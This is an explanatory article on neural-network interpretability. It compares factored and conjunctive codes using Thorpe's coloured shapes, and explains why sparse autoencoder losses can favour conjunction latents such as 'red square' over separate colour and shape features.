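# Factored Codes versus Conjunction Features in Neural Networks

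## Two ways to represent a red square

Factored codes and conjunctive codes are two ways for a neural network to represent things that vary in more than one respect. For example, a network might process pictures of coloured shapes. Under a factored code, a red square produces the network's pattern of activity for "red" plus its pattern for "square", and a red circle produces the same "red" pattern. Under a conjunctive code, a red square has its own pattern, unrelated to the patterns for other red shapes or other squares.

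The difference matters in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute. Researchers want to list the features a network uses, and their standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It can produce many entries such as "red square" and "blue circle" even when the network represents colour and shape separately. A researcher who accepted that list as accurate would misdescribe the network and probably miscount its features.

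### Activations and features

A neural network computes in layers of simple units called neurons. For any given input, each neuron outputs a number, and the numbers from one layer, in order, form that layer's activation vector. Each input therefore corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per neuron in the layer.

It would be handy if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some do, but many respond to a jumble: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in a vision network that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, which can draw on any mixture of neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector x is a weighted sum of these directions:

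x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and aᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The network can use any amount of nonlinear computation beforehand to work out whether a picture contains a square.

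The sum may have more terms than the space has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means storing extra features in these nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between features.

The literature has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the third without committing to it. The first can't distinguish the two codes, because "red", "square" and "red square" are all functions of the picture, whatever the network does with it. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) offers the more helpful intuition that a feature is a unit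 of data that is useful for later computation. In that spirit, a feature is a property that the network itself represents and uses.

### Thorpe's four codes

The coloured shapes come from a 1989 neuroscience paper, Simon Thorpe's *Local vs. Distributed Coding*, which used them to show possible codes between one in which each neuron stands for one thing and one that spreads everything over all the neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) reused the examples in a short note on superposition. Elhage and colleagues describe the set as sixteen items, four shapes in each of four colours, with every neuron either on or off.

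The local code has sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as a red square or a red triangle. Exactly one neuron is on at a time. The semi-local code uses eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes, so a red square switches on two of them. The semi-distributed code also represents colour and shape separately, but without giving each value its own neuron. In Olah's illustration, neurons A and B together represent green, D and E together represent square, and a single neuron helps to represent several colours or several shapes. The highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off switches have sixteen settings. It arbitrarily assigns a different setting to each item. A red square might switch on the second and third neurons, and a red circle the first and fourth.

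From the local to the semi-local to the highly distributed code, the number of neurons falls from sixteen to eight to four, and each item involves more of them at once. Olah argues that this scale, which the names also suggest, hides a reversal in what the features represent. The semi-local code replaces the local code's sixteen colour-shape pairs with eight reusable parts, and the highly distributed code returns to the sixteen pairs but packs them into four neurons. Olah therefore sorts the codes on two dimensions. Composition means building an item from features that combine, and superposition means packing more features into a layer than it has neurons.

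| Code | Features | Composition | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 colour-shape pairs | no | no |
| Semi-local | 4 colours, 4 shapes | yes | no |
| Semi-distributed | 4 colours, 4 shapes | yes | yes |
| Highly distributed | 16 colour-shape pairs | no | yes, as much as possible |

The semi-distributed code shows that a network can do both, although in Olah's account the two strategies compete for the same storage.

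Olah's note is informal. He warns readers to expect mistakes, disclaims novelty and asks for references to earlier work that makes the same distinction. Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, had separated the two senses of "distributed" eight months earlier. Anyone can check the distinction against the four codes, so it does not depend much on the authority of its sources.

A researcher can train a linear probe, a weighted sum of neuron outputs, to detect red in the local code, since the probe only has to add up the four neurons for red things. In the note, Olah nevertheless denies that this code has a "red" feature. The code contains the information, but no part of it represents redness by itself. A successful probe therefore does not show that a network uses a factored code.

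The word "conjunctive" is older than Thorpe's paper. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described two ways to encode the position of a dot in a plane in *Distributed Representations*, a book chapter that shares its title with Olah's note. The first uses one group of units for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical. The second, which they called conjunctive encoding, uses one unit for each pair of coordinates. They thought it could be useful when two dots appear at once, because the separate groups then don't show which horizontal coordinate belongs with which vertical one.

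### Three colours and three shapes

We can write out both codes using a smaller version of Thorpe's example. Inputs vary in two respects, called factors, which are colour and shape. Colour can be red, blue or green, and shape can be square, circle or triangle. That makes six values in total and nine combinations of colour and shape.

In a factored code each value has a vector, and the vectors add up:

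x(red, square) = b + u(red) + v(square)

The vector b is a constant background, the same for every input. Six vectors, three of type u and three of type v, generate all nine activation vectors. In a conjunctive code each combination has a vector w to itself:

x(red, square) = b + w(red square)

This takes nine vectors, and w(red square) has no particular relation to w(red circle) or w(blue square).

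With six neurons, one for each value in the order just given, and no background, the factored red square is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the red circle is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Both vectors have a 1 in the first place because both objects are red. In the conjunctive code, which uses nine neurons, the red square has a single 1 in the first place and the red circle has a single 1 in the second, so they have no active neurons in common. Neither code has to align with individual neurons. Rotating the whole space can make every neuron contribute to every shape, but the same sums still hold.

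Under the factored code, red square minus red circle equals v(square) − v(circle), and so does blue square minus blue circle, so changing the shape from circle to square moves the activation vector by the same step whatever the colour. Under the conjunctive code, this step can differ for each colour, and knowing it for red doesn't help predict it for blue.

A real network can fall between the two. Its vector for a red square may be mostly the sum of a colour part and a shape part, plus a remainder specific to red squares. This remainder, called the interaction term, is zero in a perfectly factored code.

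*PolySAE* (2026) gives the word "Starbucks" as an example from language. A linear description of a model's activations can represent the company with its own direction or as the sum of the directions for "star" and "coffee". The sum reuses existing directions, but it is the same for the coffee chain and for a passage that happens to involve both a star and coffee.

### The sparse autoencoder

Thorpe invented the codes in the example, so we can inspect them directly. In a trained network, nobody knows the features in advance, and researchers must recover them from activation vectors. To do this, they train a small second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

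It works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of numbers f, one for each entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that many entries come out as exactly zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions d in the amounts that f gives:

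x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dictionary entry, called a latent, consists of a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ that measures how strongly the SAE uses that direction for a given input. The dictionary normally has many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, to leave room for features in superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model.

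Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small. In its standard form, which appears for instance in *Latent Terms* (2026), the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents to rebuild each vector well, but they would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

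Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of active (nonzero) latents, and L1, the sum of the sizes of their activations. If three latents are active at 2, 0.5 and 0.1, then L0 is 3 and L1 is 2.6. A researcher who wants short descriptions cares mainly about L0, but L0 changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly, and the loss above penalises L1 instead. The directions d have length one because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without making the description any shorter.

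Papers differ in how they use the word "feature". Bricken and colleagues use it for the dictionary's entries, and *Position* (2025) uses it for the activation of a single latent. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) instead defines a latent as something the SAE has learned, as opposed to a feature of the data. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, likewise reserve "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for a property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. The red square example needs this distinction, because if every latent is a feature by definition, nobody can ask whether the dictionary has the right features.

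### What the network uses and what the dictionary lists

If the network uses the factored code for the nine coloured shapes, a dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, rebuilds every activation vector exactly, with an L0 of 2. A dictionary of nine latents also does this, with an L0 of 1, because each sum u + v is a vector that a single latent can point along. These nine are conjunction latents, each of which fires only when a particular colour and shape occur together.

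Reconstruction error is zero for both dictionaries, so it cannot distinguish them. The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong one, with a "red triangle" feature instead of separate "red" and "triangle" features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The loss also has no term for what the rest of the network does with the vector. Bricken and colleagues deliberately left such effects out of the training and kept them for checking the results afterwards.

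The opposite mistake is harder to make. If the network gives the nine combinations nine independent directions, six latents cannot rebuild them, because sums of six vectors span at most six dimensions. But whether the network uses "red square" as a unit also depends on what later layers do with the activation vectors. Even if colour and shape simply add up in one layer, the network can use "red square" as a unit in the next, where a neuron can add the "red" and "square" parts and fire only when the total is high enough for both to be present.

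It is also uncertain whether networks have a definite set of features at all. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether features are real parts of a model or a convenient description after the fact. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that features are real and ask when a dictionary must find them. They prove that if every combination of up to K features occurs among the inputs, at freely varying strengths, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active entries per input. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and needs a clumsy phrase to describe it.

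The theorem does not cover coloured shapes. Every shape in the set has exactly one colour, so the set contains no case that the nine-entry dictionary would fail on. The code the network uses for a red square may therefore differ from the code the dictionary lists. For these nine shapes, a dictionary of nine conjunctions is compatible with the network using either a factored code or conjunction features.

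## What each code costs and what can be computed from it

Whether it is useful for a network to represent "red square" as a unit depends partly on the resources the alternatives require. A factored code needs far fewer vectors than a conjunctive one, and it extends to combinations absent from the network's training data. But a weighted sum of the factored code's neurons cannot make some simple distinctions between coloured shapes.

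### Vectors and dimensions

If inputs vary in k factors, each with n possible values, a factored code needs n × k vectors and a conjunctive code needs nᵏ. The difference is small for three colours and three shapes, but with five factors of ten values each, a factored code needs 50 vectors and a conjunctive code needs 100,000.

The number of dimensions differs in much the same way. Without superposition, nine unrelated vectors take up nine dimensions. The nine sums in the factored code take up only five, one fewer than the six vectors that generate them. In the six-neuron example, the three colour neurons always add up to 1 and so do the three shape neurons, so any five of the six activations determine the sixth. A factored code with k factors of n values each takes up k(n − 1) + 1 dimensions, or 46 for five factors of ten values.

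### The volume argument

Superposition can shrink both codes, but not equally. Olah explains why by counting the patterns of activity each kind of feature needs. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can be present or absent in any combination, the layer needs 2ⁿ patterns, so n can't be larger than m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent 2ᵐ of them. Four neurons can therefore represent either four freely combining features or the sixteen items of Thorpe's highly distributed code.

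Many sets of features fall between these extremes because they combine, but only a few at a time. If at most two of 100 features are ever present, there are 5,051 possible patterns, of which one is empty, 100 have a single feature and 4,950 have a pair. Thirteen neurons can represent all of these, since they have 8,192 patterns, whereas 100 freely combining features would need 100 neurons. Olah describes the combinations that never or rarely occur as holes in which a network can store other features. Thorpe's semi-distributed code uses such holes. An object has only one colour and one shape, so the colours can share neurons with each other, and so can the shapes.

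This counting shows that enough patterns exist, but a later layer also has to read them. Suppose a single neuron outputs +1 for red and −1 for blue. A second neuron that applies a ReLU to this output responds only to red, and a third that reverses the sign before applying the ReLU responds only to blue. Both fail when red and blue occur together, because the two values cancel out. Without the ReLU, the readout for red is also wrong whenever blue appears alone. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variation, while the best linear readout misses at least half.

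### Combinations the network has not met

Because the step from square to circle is the same for every colour in a factored code, the vectors for some combinations determine the others. For example,

x(blue, circle) = x(blue, square) + x(red, circle) − x(red, square)

Anyone who knows the vectors for the three red shapes, the blue square and the green square can work out the remaining four in this way.

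The five have to be well chosen. Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle and green triangle also include every colour and every shape, but the green triangle shares neither its colour nor its shape with the others. We therefore can't tell how much of its vector comes from "green" and how much from "triangle", so we can't compute the vector for a green circle. One way that always works is to start from any combination and change one factor at a time. For five factors of ten values each, this takes 46 combinations, from which we can compute the vectors for the other 99,954.

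A conjunctive code has no such equations, so all nine vectors have to be learned separately. A neuron that detects red from a conjunctive code also has to learn a separate weight for each shape, because examples of red squares and red circles don't determine its weight for red triangles. With a factored code, the neuron can use the "red" direction for every shape.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, applied the same algebra to photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. They assumed that bird and background contribute separately to the log-probability of an image, rather than to an activation vector, so three of the four bird-background combinations determine the fourth. They also proved that when combinations are chosen at random, the number needed grows almost in proportion to the number of attributes, while the number of combinations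 they cover grows exponentially.

In another test, classifiers were trained on images with one of the four groups removed. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was 43.0%, averaged over the choice of missing group. A classifier designed around the additive assumption reached 78.7%. Ordinary training reached only 62.3% even with all four groups present, so the missing group doesn't explain the whole difference.

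A network may fail to learn a factored code even when one would help. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, proved that if the vectors are additive and otherwise independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that handles the rest. For three colours and three shapes, that means six combinations, one more than the minimum. They then trained image networks from scratch on six of nine combinations. Accuracy was near 100% on those six but dropped sharply on the other three, by about 78% for recognising handwritten digits in new colours.

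In a harder version with only one combination per value, quadrupling the number of training images still left a large gap. Adding more varied combinations helped much more. Once training covered over three quarters of the possible combinations, the activation vectors became close to additive, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets. An additive code would have let these networks generalize from few combinations, but they acquired it only after training on many. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a theorem for the converse, that generalizing to new combinations requires an additive code.

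### What a linear readout cannot select

Olah gives an example of a task that suits the local code: a neuron in the next layer should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. No linear readout of a factored code can do this. A linear readout multiplies the activation vector by a list of weights r and compares the result with a threshold t. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

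- r·x(black, circle) > t
- r·x(white, triangle) > t
- r·x(black, triangle) ≤ t
- r·x(white, circle) ≤ t

Adding the first two conditions shows that r·[x(black, circle) + x(white, triangle)] is greater than 2t. Adding the last two shows that r·[x(black, triangle) + x(white, circle)] is at most 2t. But in a factored code the two sums in brackets are the same vector, since each contains the vectors for black, white, circle and triangle once, plus two copies of the background. The same number would therefore have to be both greater than 2t and at most 2t, which is impossible.

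The proof uses only additivity, so adding neurons, rotating the space or training the readout for longer won't help. There are three ways to divide the four objects into two pairs. A linear readout can divide them by colour or by shape, but not in the third way. The third division is a form of exclusive or (XOR), a standard example of a problem that a single linear threshold can't solve.

With one neuron for each combination, the readout only has to give a weight of 1 to the neurons for black circles and white triangles, and 0 to the other two. It can pick out any of the 65,536 possible subsets of Thorpe's sixteen items in the same way. This works because the sixteen items have linearly independent vectors, which is impossible when the code uses only four neurons. Olah points out that a linear probe generally can't select even a colour or a shape from the densest code.

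A network can also keep the factored code and add a conjunction where one is needed. Let B be 1 for black and 0 for white, and let C be 1 for a circle and 0 for a triangle. One extra neuron computes h = ReLU(B + C − 1), which is 1 for a black circle and 0 otherwise. The sum 1 − B − C + 2h is then 1 for black circles and white triangles, and 0 for the other two combinations.

A factored code gives a red square beside a blue circle the same sum as a blue square beside a red circle, so the sum doesn't determine which color belongs to which shape. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's two dots cause the same problem. Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways to preserve the pairing, such as multiplying each object's vector by a different matrix before adding the vectors.

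### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists found the same limit when studying the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning and following rules. Many of its neurons respond to mixtures of the things an animal has to keep track of, which is called mixed selectivity. Miller and Fusi (2013) explain why this is useful with a task in which picture A goes with A′ and picture B goes with B′. If each neuron responds to only one picture, a linear readout can't accept both correct pairs while rejecting A with B′ and B with A′. They solve this by adding a neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only after picture A, which serves the same purpose as h above.

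The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron that only adds a colour signal to a shape signal is part of a rotated factored code and doesn't add a dimension or make any new division possible.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues looked for nonlinear mixing in recordings from two monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. The combinations of pictures and type of memory test made 24 conditions. The researchers estimated the number of dimensions from how many ways of dividing the conditions into two classes a linear readout could learn. The estimate rose to the maximum of 24 for the recorded responses, but stayed below 8 for simulated neurons that each responded to one variable. An additive code could have at most 8 dimensions: one for the background, one for the type of test and three for each picture. As Shi and colleagues note, reaching 24 required a larger population, which Rigotti's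 team made by resampling the recorded neurons. The number of dimensions also fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test.

In a review of this work, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) concluded that many dimensions allow a simple linear readout to produce a huge number of different responses. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* adds that mixing can make a code more reliable even when no linear readout needs it. But Shi and colleagues discuss a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma in which mixing made it harder to recover the separate stimuli from noisy responses. That analysis assumed non-negative mixing weights and considered only certain kinds of readout.

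Mixing can also reduce generalisation. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains the trade-off with coloured shapes. Suppose a linear readout is trained to tell circles from triangles using only red objects, then tested on blue ones. It works on the blue objects if the activation vectors for the four colour-shape combinations form a square, with colour along one side and shape along the other, but a linear readout can't compute XOR from that arrangement. If the vectors lie at random positions instead, XOR becomes possible, but the shape readout doesn't transfer to blue objects.

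*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) distorts the square to show that a compromise exists. Three neurons can illustrate this. The first outputs +1 for black and −1 for white, and the second outputs +1 for a circle and −1 for a triangle. The third carries the interaction term, outputting +e for black circles and white triangles and −e for the other two combinations. When e is 0, the code is perfectly factored. When e is 1, the four vectors are all equally far apart, as they would be in a conjunctive code with a neuron for each combination.

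A simple shape readout learned only from black objects uses as its weights the step from black triangle to black circle, (0, 2, 2e). Its output is ±(2 + 2e²) for black shapes and ±(2 − 2e²) for white ones. At e = 0.5, these are ±2.5 and ±1.5, so the readout still identifies every white shape, and the third neuron separates the two pairs that a factored code can't. At e = 1, the output for white shapes is zero and the readout no longer transfers. A moderate interaction term therefore allows the readout to transfer and the pairs to be separated, although noise in the neurons limits how small the term can be.

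Bernardi and colleagues found something like this compromise in monkeys that had learned a task with two sets of rules, which switched without warning. In the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, readouts for several variables also worked on conditions left out of their training, and many other divisions of the conditions could still be read out. Simulated networks showed the same pattern. The balance can vary between individuals. Fascianelli and colleagues studied two monkeys that were equally accurate at a task in which a visual cue indicated a rule. When the cue appeared, the readout for the cue's shape transferred best in one monkey, and the readout for the rule transferred best in the other.

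Experience also affects the code. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that distinguished two contexts with one set of colours tended at first not to distinguish them with another. After learning, their context preferences carried over between the sets (r = 0.37).

Shi and colleagues distinguish mixed selectivity, which concerns how many dimensions the activity occupies across conditions, from superposition, which concerns how many features a readout can recover from a layer of fixed width.

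### Computing many conjunctions at once

Giving each pairwise conjunction its own neuron requires m(m − 1)/2 neurons for m features, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons, provided only a few features are present at a time.

In one construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, with its threshold set so that it fires when at least two of them are present. One neuron might connect to "red", "square", "striped" and many other features. Averaging all the neurons connected to both "red" and "square" gives a readout of "red and square". If both features are present, all of these neurons fire. If the object is red and striped but not square, only those also connected to "striped" fire, so the average stays low.

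The paper's abstract states that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. In the theorems, that figure applies to deep networks that alternate between computing ANDs and correcting the accumulated errors, while about √m neurons are enough for a single layer with inputs in superposition.

| Method | Neurons for m features, ignoring logarithmic factors except where shown |
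|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | m²/2 |
| Shared neurons, one layer, each input feature on its own neuron | a power of log m |
| Shared neurons, one layer, inputs in superposition | √m |
| Deep circuit of width m, with error correction | m^(2/3) |

For 1,000 features, √m is about 32 and m^(2/3) is 100, but the omitted factors can be enormous. In the second row, they include the eighth power of log m, which Shi and colleagues calculate as about 25 billion for a million features. The theorems describe how the required network size grows for very large m and don't give the size of a practical network.

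In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that if a network design can compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs, depending on how its weights are set, then a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The same layer could store exponentially many features, and this difference matters for estimates of how many a network holds.

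This is consistent with the √m result, in which far fewer than m neurons compute roughly m²/2 ANDs, because the tasks differ, as Shi and colleagues explain. Hänni and colleagues compute one fixed collection, the AND of every pair, while Adler and Shavit's design must be able to produce any list of ANDs in any order, and its weights have to specify which list.

It is less clear how far trained networks use such methods. Shi and colleagues report that small networks trained on pairwise ANDs learned a version of one of Adler and Shavit's techniques, in which signals for the same output share a channel. But Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights almost always makes every pairwise AND available to a linear readout. A probe that detects "red square" in a trained network may therefore be detecting a by-product of the layer's width that no later layer uses.

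## Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

Six factor latents and nine conjunction latents rebuild the coloured shapes equally well, but the conjunctions have a lower sparsity penalty, so the loss favours them. *MetaSAEs* (2026) points out that the usual loss does not directly penalise a latent that blends several features.

### Counting latents and adding up activations

For colour and shape, L0 is 2 with factor latents and 1 with conjunction latents. With k factors, L0 is k with factor latents and still 1 with conjunction latents, however many values each factor has. The example of nine conjunction latents against six factor latents comes from Smith (2024). In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith warned that an SAE with too many latents could memorise the combinations.

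The standard loss penalises L1 instead, which depends on the sizes of the activations. Suppose k factors contribute perpendicular vectors, each of length A. Dictionary directions have length one, so each factor latent needs an activation of A, and L1 is kA. A conjunction latent points along the sum of the k vectors, which has length A√k by Pythagoras' theorem. It can represent the sum with a single activation, so L1 is A√k. For two factors, this reduces L1 from 2A to 1.41A, a reduction of 29%, and for four factors it halves L1. A comment on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) works through the two-factor case.

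The combination has a lower L1 whenever two parts with different directions occur together, even if those directions aren't perpendicular, because the sum of two vectors is shorter than their lengths added together unless they point the same way. The difference shrinks as the directions get closer.

According to the same comment, this is also roughly why researchers expect an L1 penalty to find real features. If the network had a single feature along the diagonal, describing it with two latents at right angles would incur a larger penalty than using one latent along the diagonal. The penalty favours directions along which the activation vectors lie, and the vectors for red squares lie along the diagonal whether or not the network treats "red square" as a unit.

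### How the encoder detects a pair

A sparse description only helps if the encoder can produce it. It has to turn on "red square" for red squares and leave it off for red circles, using one weighted sum and a ReLU. A reader's comment on Till (2024), *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, shows how. Let x and y be 1 or 0 depending on whether each of two features is present. With the scale adjusted for directions of length one, the three latents are

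f₁ = ReLU(x − y)

f₂ = ReLU(y − x)

f₃ = √2 · ReLU(x + y − 1)

When only the first feature is present, only f₁ is active. When both are present, the subtractions turn off f₁ and f₂, and f₃ equals √2, the length of the combined vector. f₃ is the same kind of neuron that Hänni and colleagues use in their simplest circuit, which has one neuron for each pair. The subtractions matter as much as the threshold, because without them f₁ and f₂ would stay active alongside f₃ and L0 would rise to 3.

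Coloured shapes are easier, because every object has exactly one colour and one shape. By our calculation, the encoder doesn't need a threshold. The "red square" latent can give a weight of 1/√2 to both red and square, and −1/√2 to each of the other four values. If colour and shape both have strength A, a red square produces √2·A. A red circle produces zero, because the contributions from its colour and shape cancel out, and a blue circle produces a negative number, which the ReLU removes.

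This works for any A, as long as colour and shape are equally strong. If colour is stronger than shape, the two no longer cancel for a red circle, and the "red square" latent activates when it shouldn't.

### Till's three features

In the coloured-shapes example there is room for every combination. Till considered a case where there isn't, in which a layer has three features and the SAE has three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, with their strengths in roughly the same ratio each time. Feature 3 is much rarer.

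A researcher would like the SAE to learn one latent per feature. It may instead learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together, which leaves no latent for feature 3. Reconstruction is then worse whenever feature 3 occurs, but the SAE activates one latent instead of two whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. If they occur together often enough and the penalty weight λ is high enough, the total loss is lower than with one latent per feature.

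We can estimate how common the pair has to be. Suppose that the three features are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when present, and feature 3 only occurs by itself. Each time the pair occurs, the combined latent lowers the penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ. Each time feature 3 occurs, its absence from the dictionary adds a squared error of 1 but avoids a penalty of λ. Dropping feature 3 therefore lowers the loss if

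0.59λ × (frequency of the pair) > (1 − λ) × (frequency of feature 3)

At λ = 0.1, the pair has to be about 15 times as common as feature 3, and at λ = 0.2 about 7 times. These figures ignore the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in every activation. Including it would raise both a little.

Till warned that a researcher would then learn nothing about feature 3 from the dictionary, and that the latent for the pair might still have a reasonable-sounding interpretation, so looking at the inputs that activate it wouldn't necessarily reveal that it is a combination.

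Till thought a lower λ might bring feature 3 back but reduce sparsity, and he doubted that a good intermediate value exists. A fourth latent would solve the problem if features 1 and 2 always had the same ratio of strengths. If the ratio varied, the SAE might use the fourth latent for a second version of the pair, with more of feature 1 and less of feature 2, instead of feature 3. Till suggested that this competition could explain why larger dictionaries contain increasingly specific latents, such as one for "the" in mathematical prose and others for "the" in particular branches of mathematics. He proposed an extra penalty on similar dictionary directions.

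### When combinations win

The example of nine latents against six overstates how much the number of latents matters. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses red and blue squares and circles. These have four factor values and four combinations, so the conjunctions need no extra latents.

With three colours and three shapes, an SAE can shift from factors to conjunctions gradually as the number of latents grows. If all nine objects are equally common, adding a "red square" latent to the six factor latents lowers the average L0 from 2 to 1.89. With eight latents, the SAE can replace "red" with "red square", "red circle" and "red triangle", lowering the average to 1.67. With nine, it can have one latent for each object, for an L0 of 1.

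When there are many factors, an SAE has too few latents to represent every full conjunction, but it may have enough for partial ones. Five factors of ten values each have 100,000 combinations. An SAE that combines the first factor with the second and the third with the fourth, and represents the fifth separately, needs only 210 latents and has an L0 of 3. The factored dictionary has 50 latents and an L0 of 5.

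Another comment on Till's post describes the extreme case, in which an SAE with infinitely many latents and unlimited data could give every input its own latent, with perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity. Till replied that a one-layer encoder couldn't stop a latent from also responding to nearby inputs, unless all the inputs had the same size.

When latents are limited, the frequency of each combination decides which ones are worth including. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, calculated the effect for two features that are either on or off. If A occurs with probability p(A), B with probability p(B), and both together with probability p(AB), then two separate latents give an average L0 of p(A) + p(B). Adding a latent for the pair, and turning off the other two when it fires, gives

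L0 = p(A) + p(B) − p(AB)

The saving is always positive, even for independent features, but it may be tiny. If A and B each occur in 10% of inputs and are independent, they coincide in 1% of inputs, and the pair latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. If they instead coincide in 5% of inputs, it lowers L0 to 0.15. Rare combinations also give the SAE few examples to learn from. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough for a dictionary to find, while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

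The strengths also have to stay roughly in proportion, because one latent has only one direction. Suppose a pair latent points midway between two perpendicular features. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.5, the latent leaves out 10% of the vector's squared length. If one feature is almost absent, the error approaches 50%. More latents can cover the range of ratios. By our calculation, two evenly spaced directions limit the error to about 15%, and four limit it to about 4%. The SAE then has several latents for one pair, which is the crowding that Till feared. The theorem by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg that protects the original features also assumes that strengths vary freely.

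A strong penalty is necessary only when the combination makes reconstruction worse, either because its strengths vary or because it displaces another feature. If both dictionaries reconstruct the vectors exactly, any positive λ favours the sparser one. Accordingly, in a comment about pairs whose strengths always match, Till expected the diagonal directions to be optimal for every λ. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* likewise argues that changing the penalty weight probably wouldn't restore colour and shape as separate latents.

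### Several values at once

All of this assumes one colour and one shape at a time. Lucius Bushnaq, answering a comment on the Apollo post, gave a counterexample with two groups of nine features, in which an average of three features are active in each group. If the groups are colours and shapes, with exactly three of each present, a dictionary of 18 factor latents has an L0 of 6. A dictionary of 81 conjunction latents has an L0 of 9, provided that a latent fires for every pair of an active colour and an active shape. He concluded that a well-tuned SAE should learn the factors, but added that the sparser dictionary still might not contain the features the network uses.

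If *a* features are active in one group and *b* in the other, the factored dictionary has an L0 of *a* + *b* and the conjunctive one has an L0 of *a* × *b*. The conjunctive dictionary has the lower L0 only when *a* or *b* is 1. The two are equal when *a* and *b* are both 2, and the factored dictionary has the lower L0 for anything larger. With more than two groups, the comparison is still between the sum of the active counts and their product. For three groups with two active features each, the factored L0 is 6 and the conjunctive L0 is 8.

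But this count assumes that all nine active pairs fire, which isn't necessary. If colours 1, 4 and 7 occur with shapes 2, 5 and 9, the three latents "1 and 2", "4 and 5" and "7 and 9" include each active value once. When all the values have the same strength, these three latents rebuild the vector exactly. Any of the six ways to match the colours with the shapes works.

The comparison also changes if we measure L1, again taking the 18 vectors to be perpendicular with strength A:

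| Active latents | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6 | 6A |
| All nine active pairs | 9 | 4.24A |
| Three matched pairs | 3 | 4.24A |

When all nine pairs fire, each has a third of the strength of a matched pair, so their total strength is the same as that of three matched pairs. By our calculation, the counterexample therefore holds for L0 but not for the L1 penalty in the standard loss.

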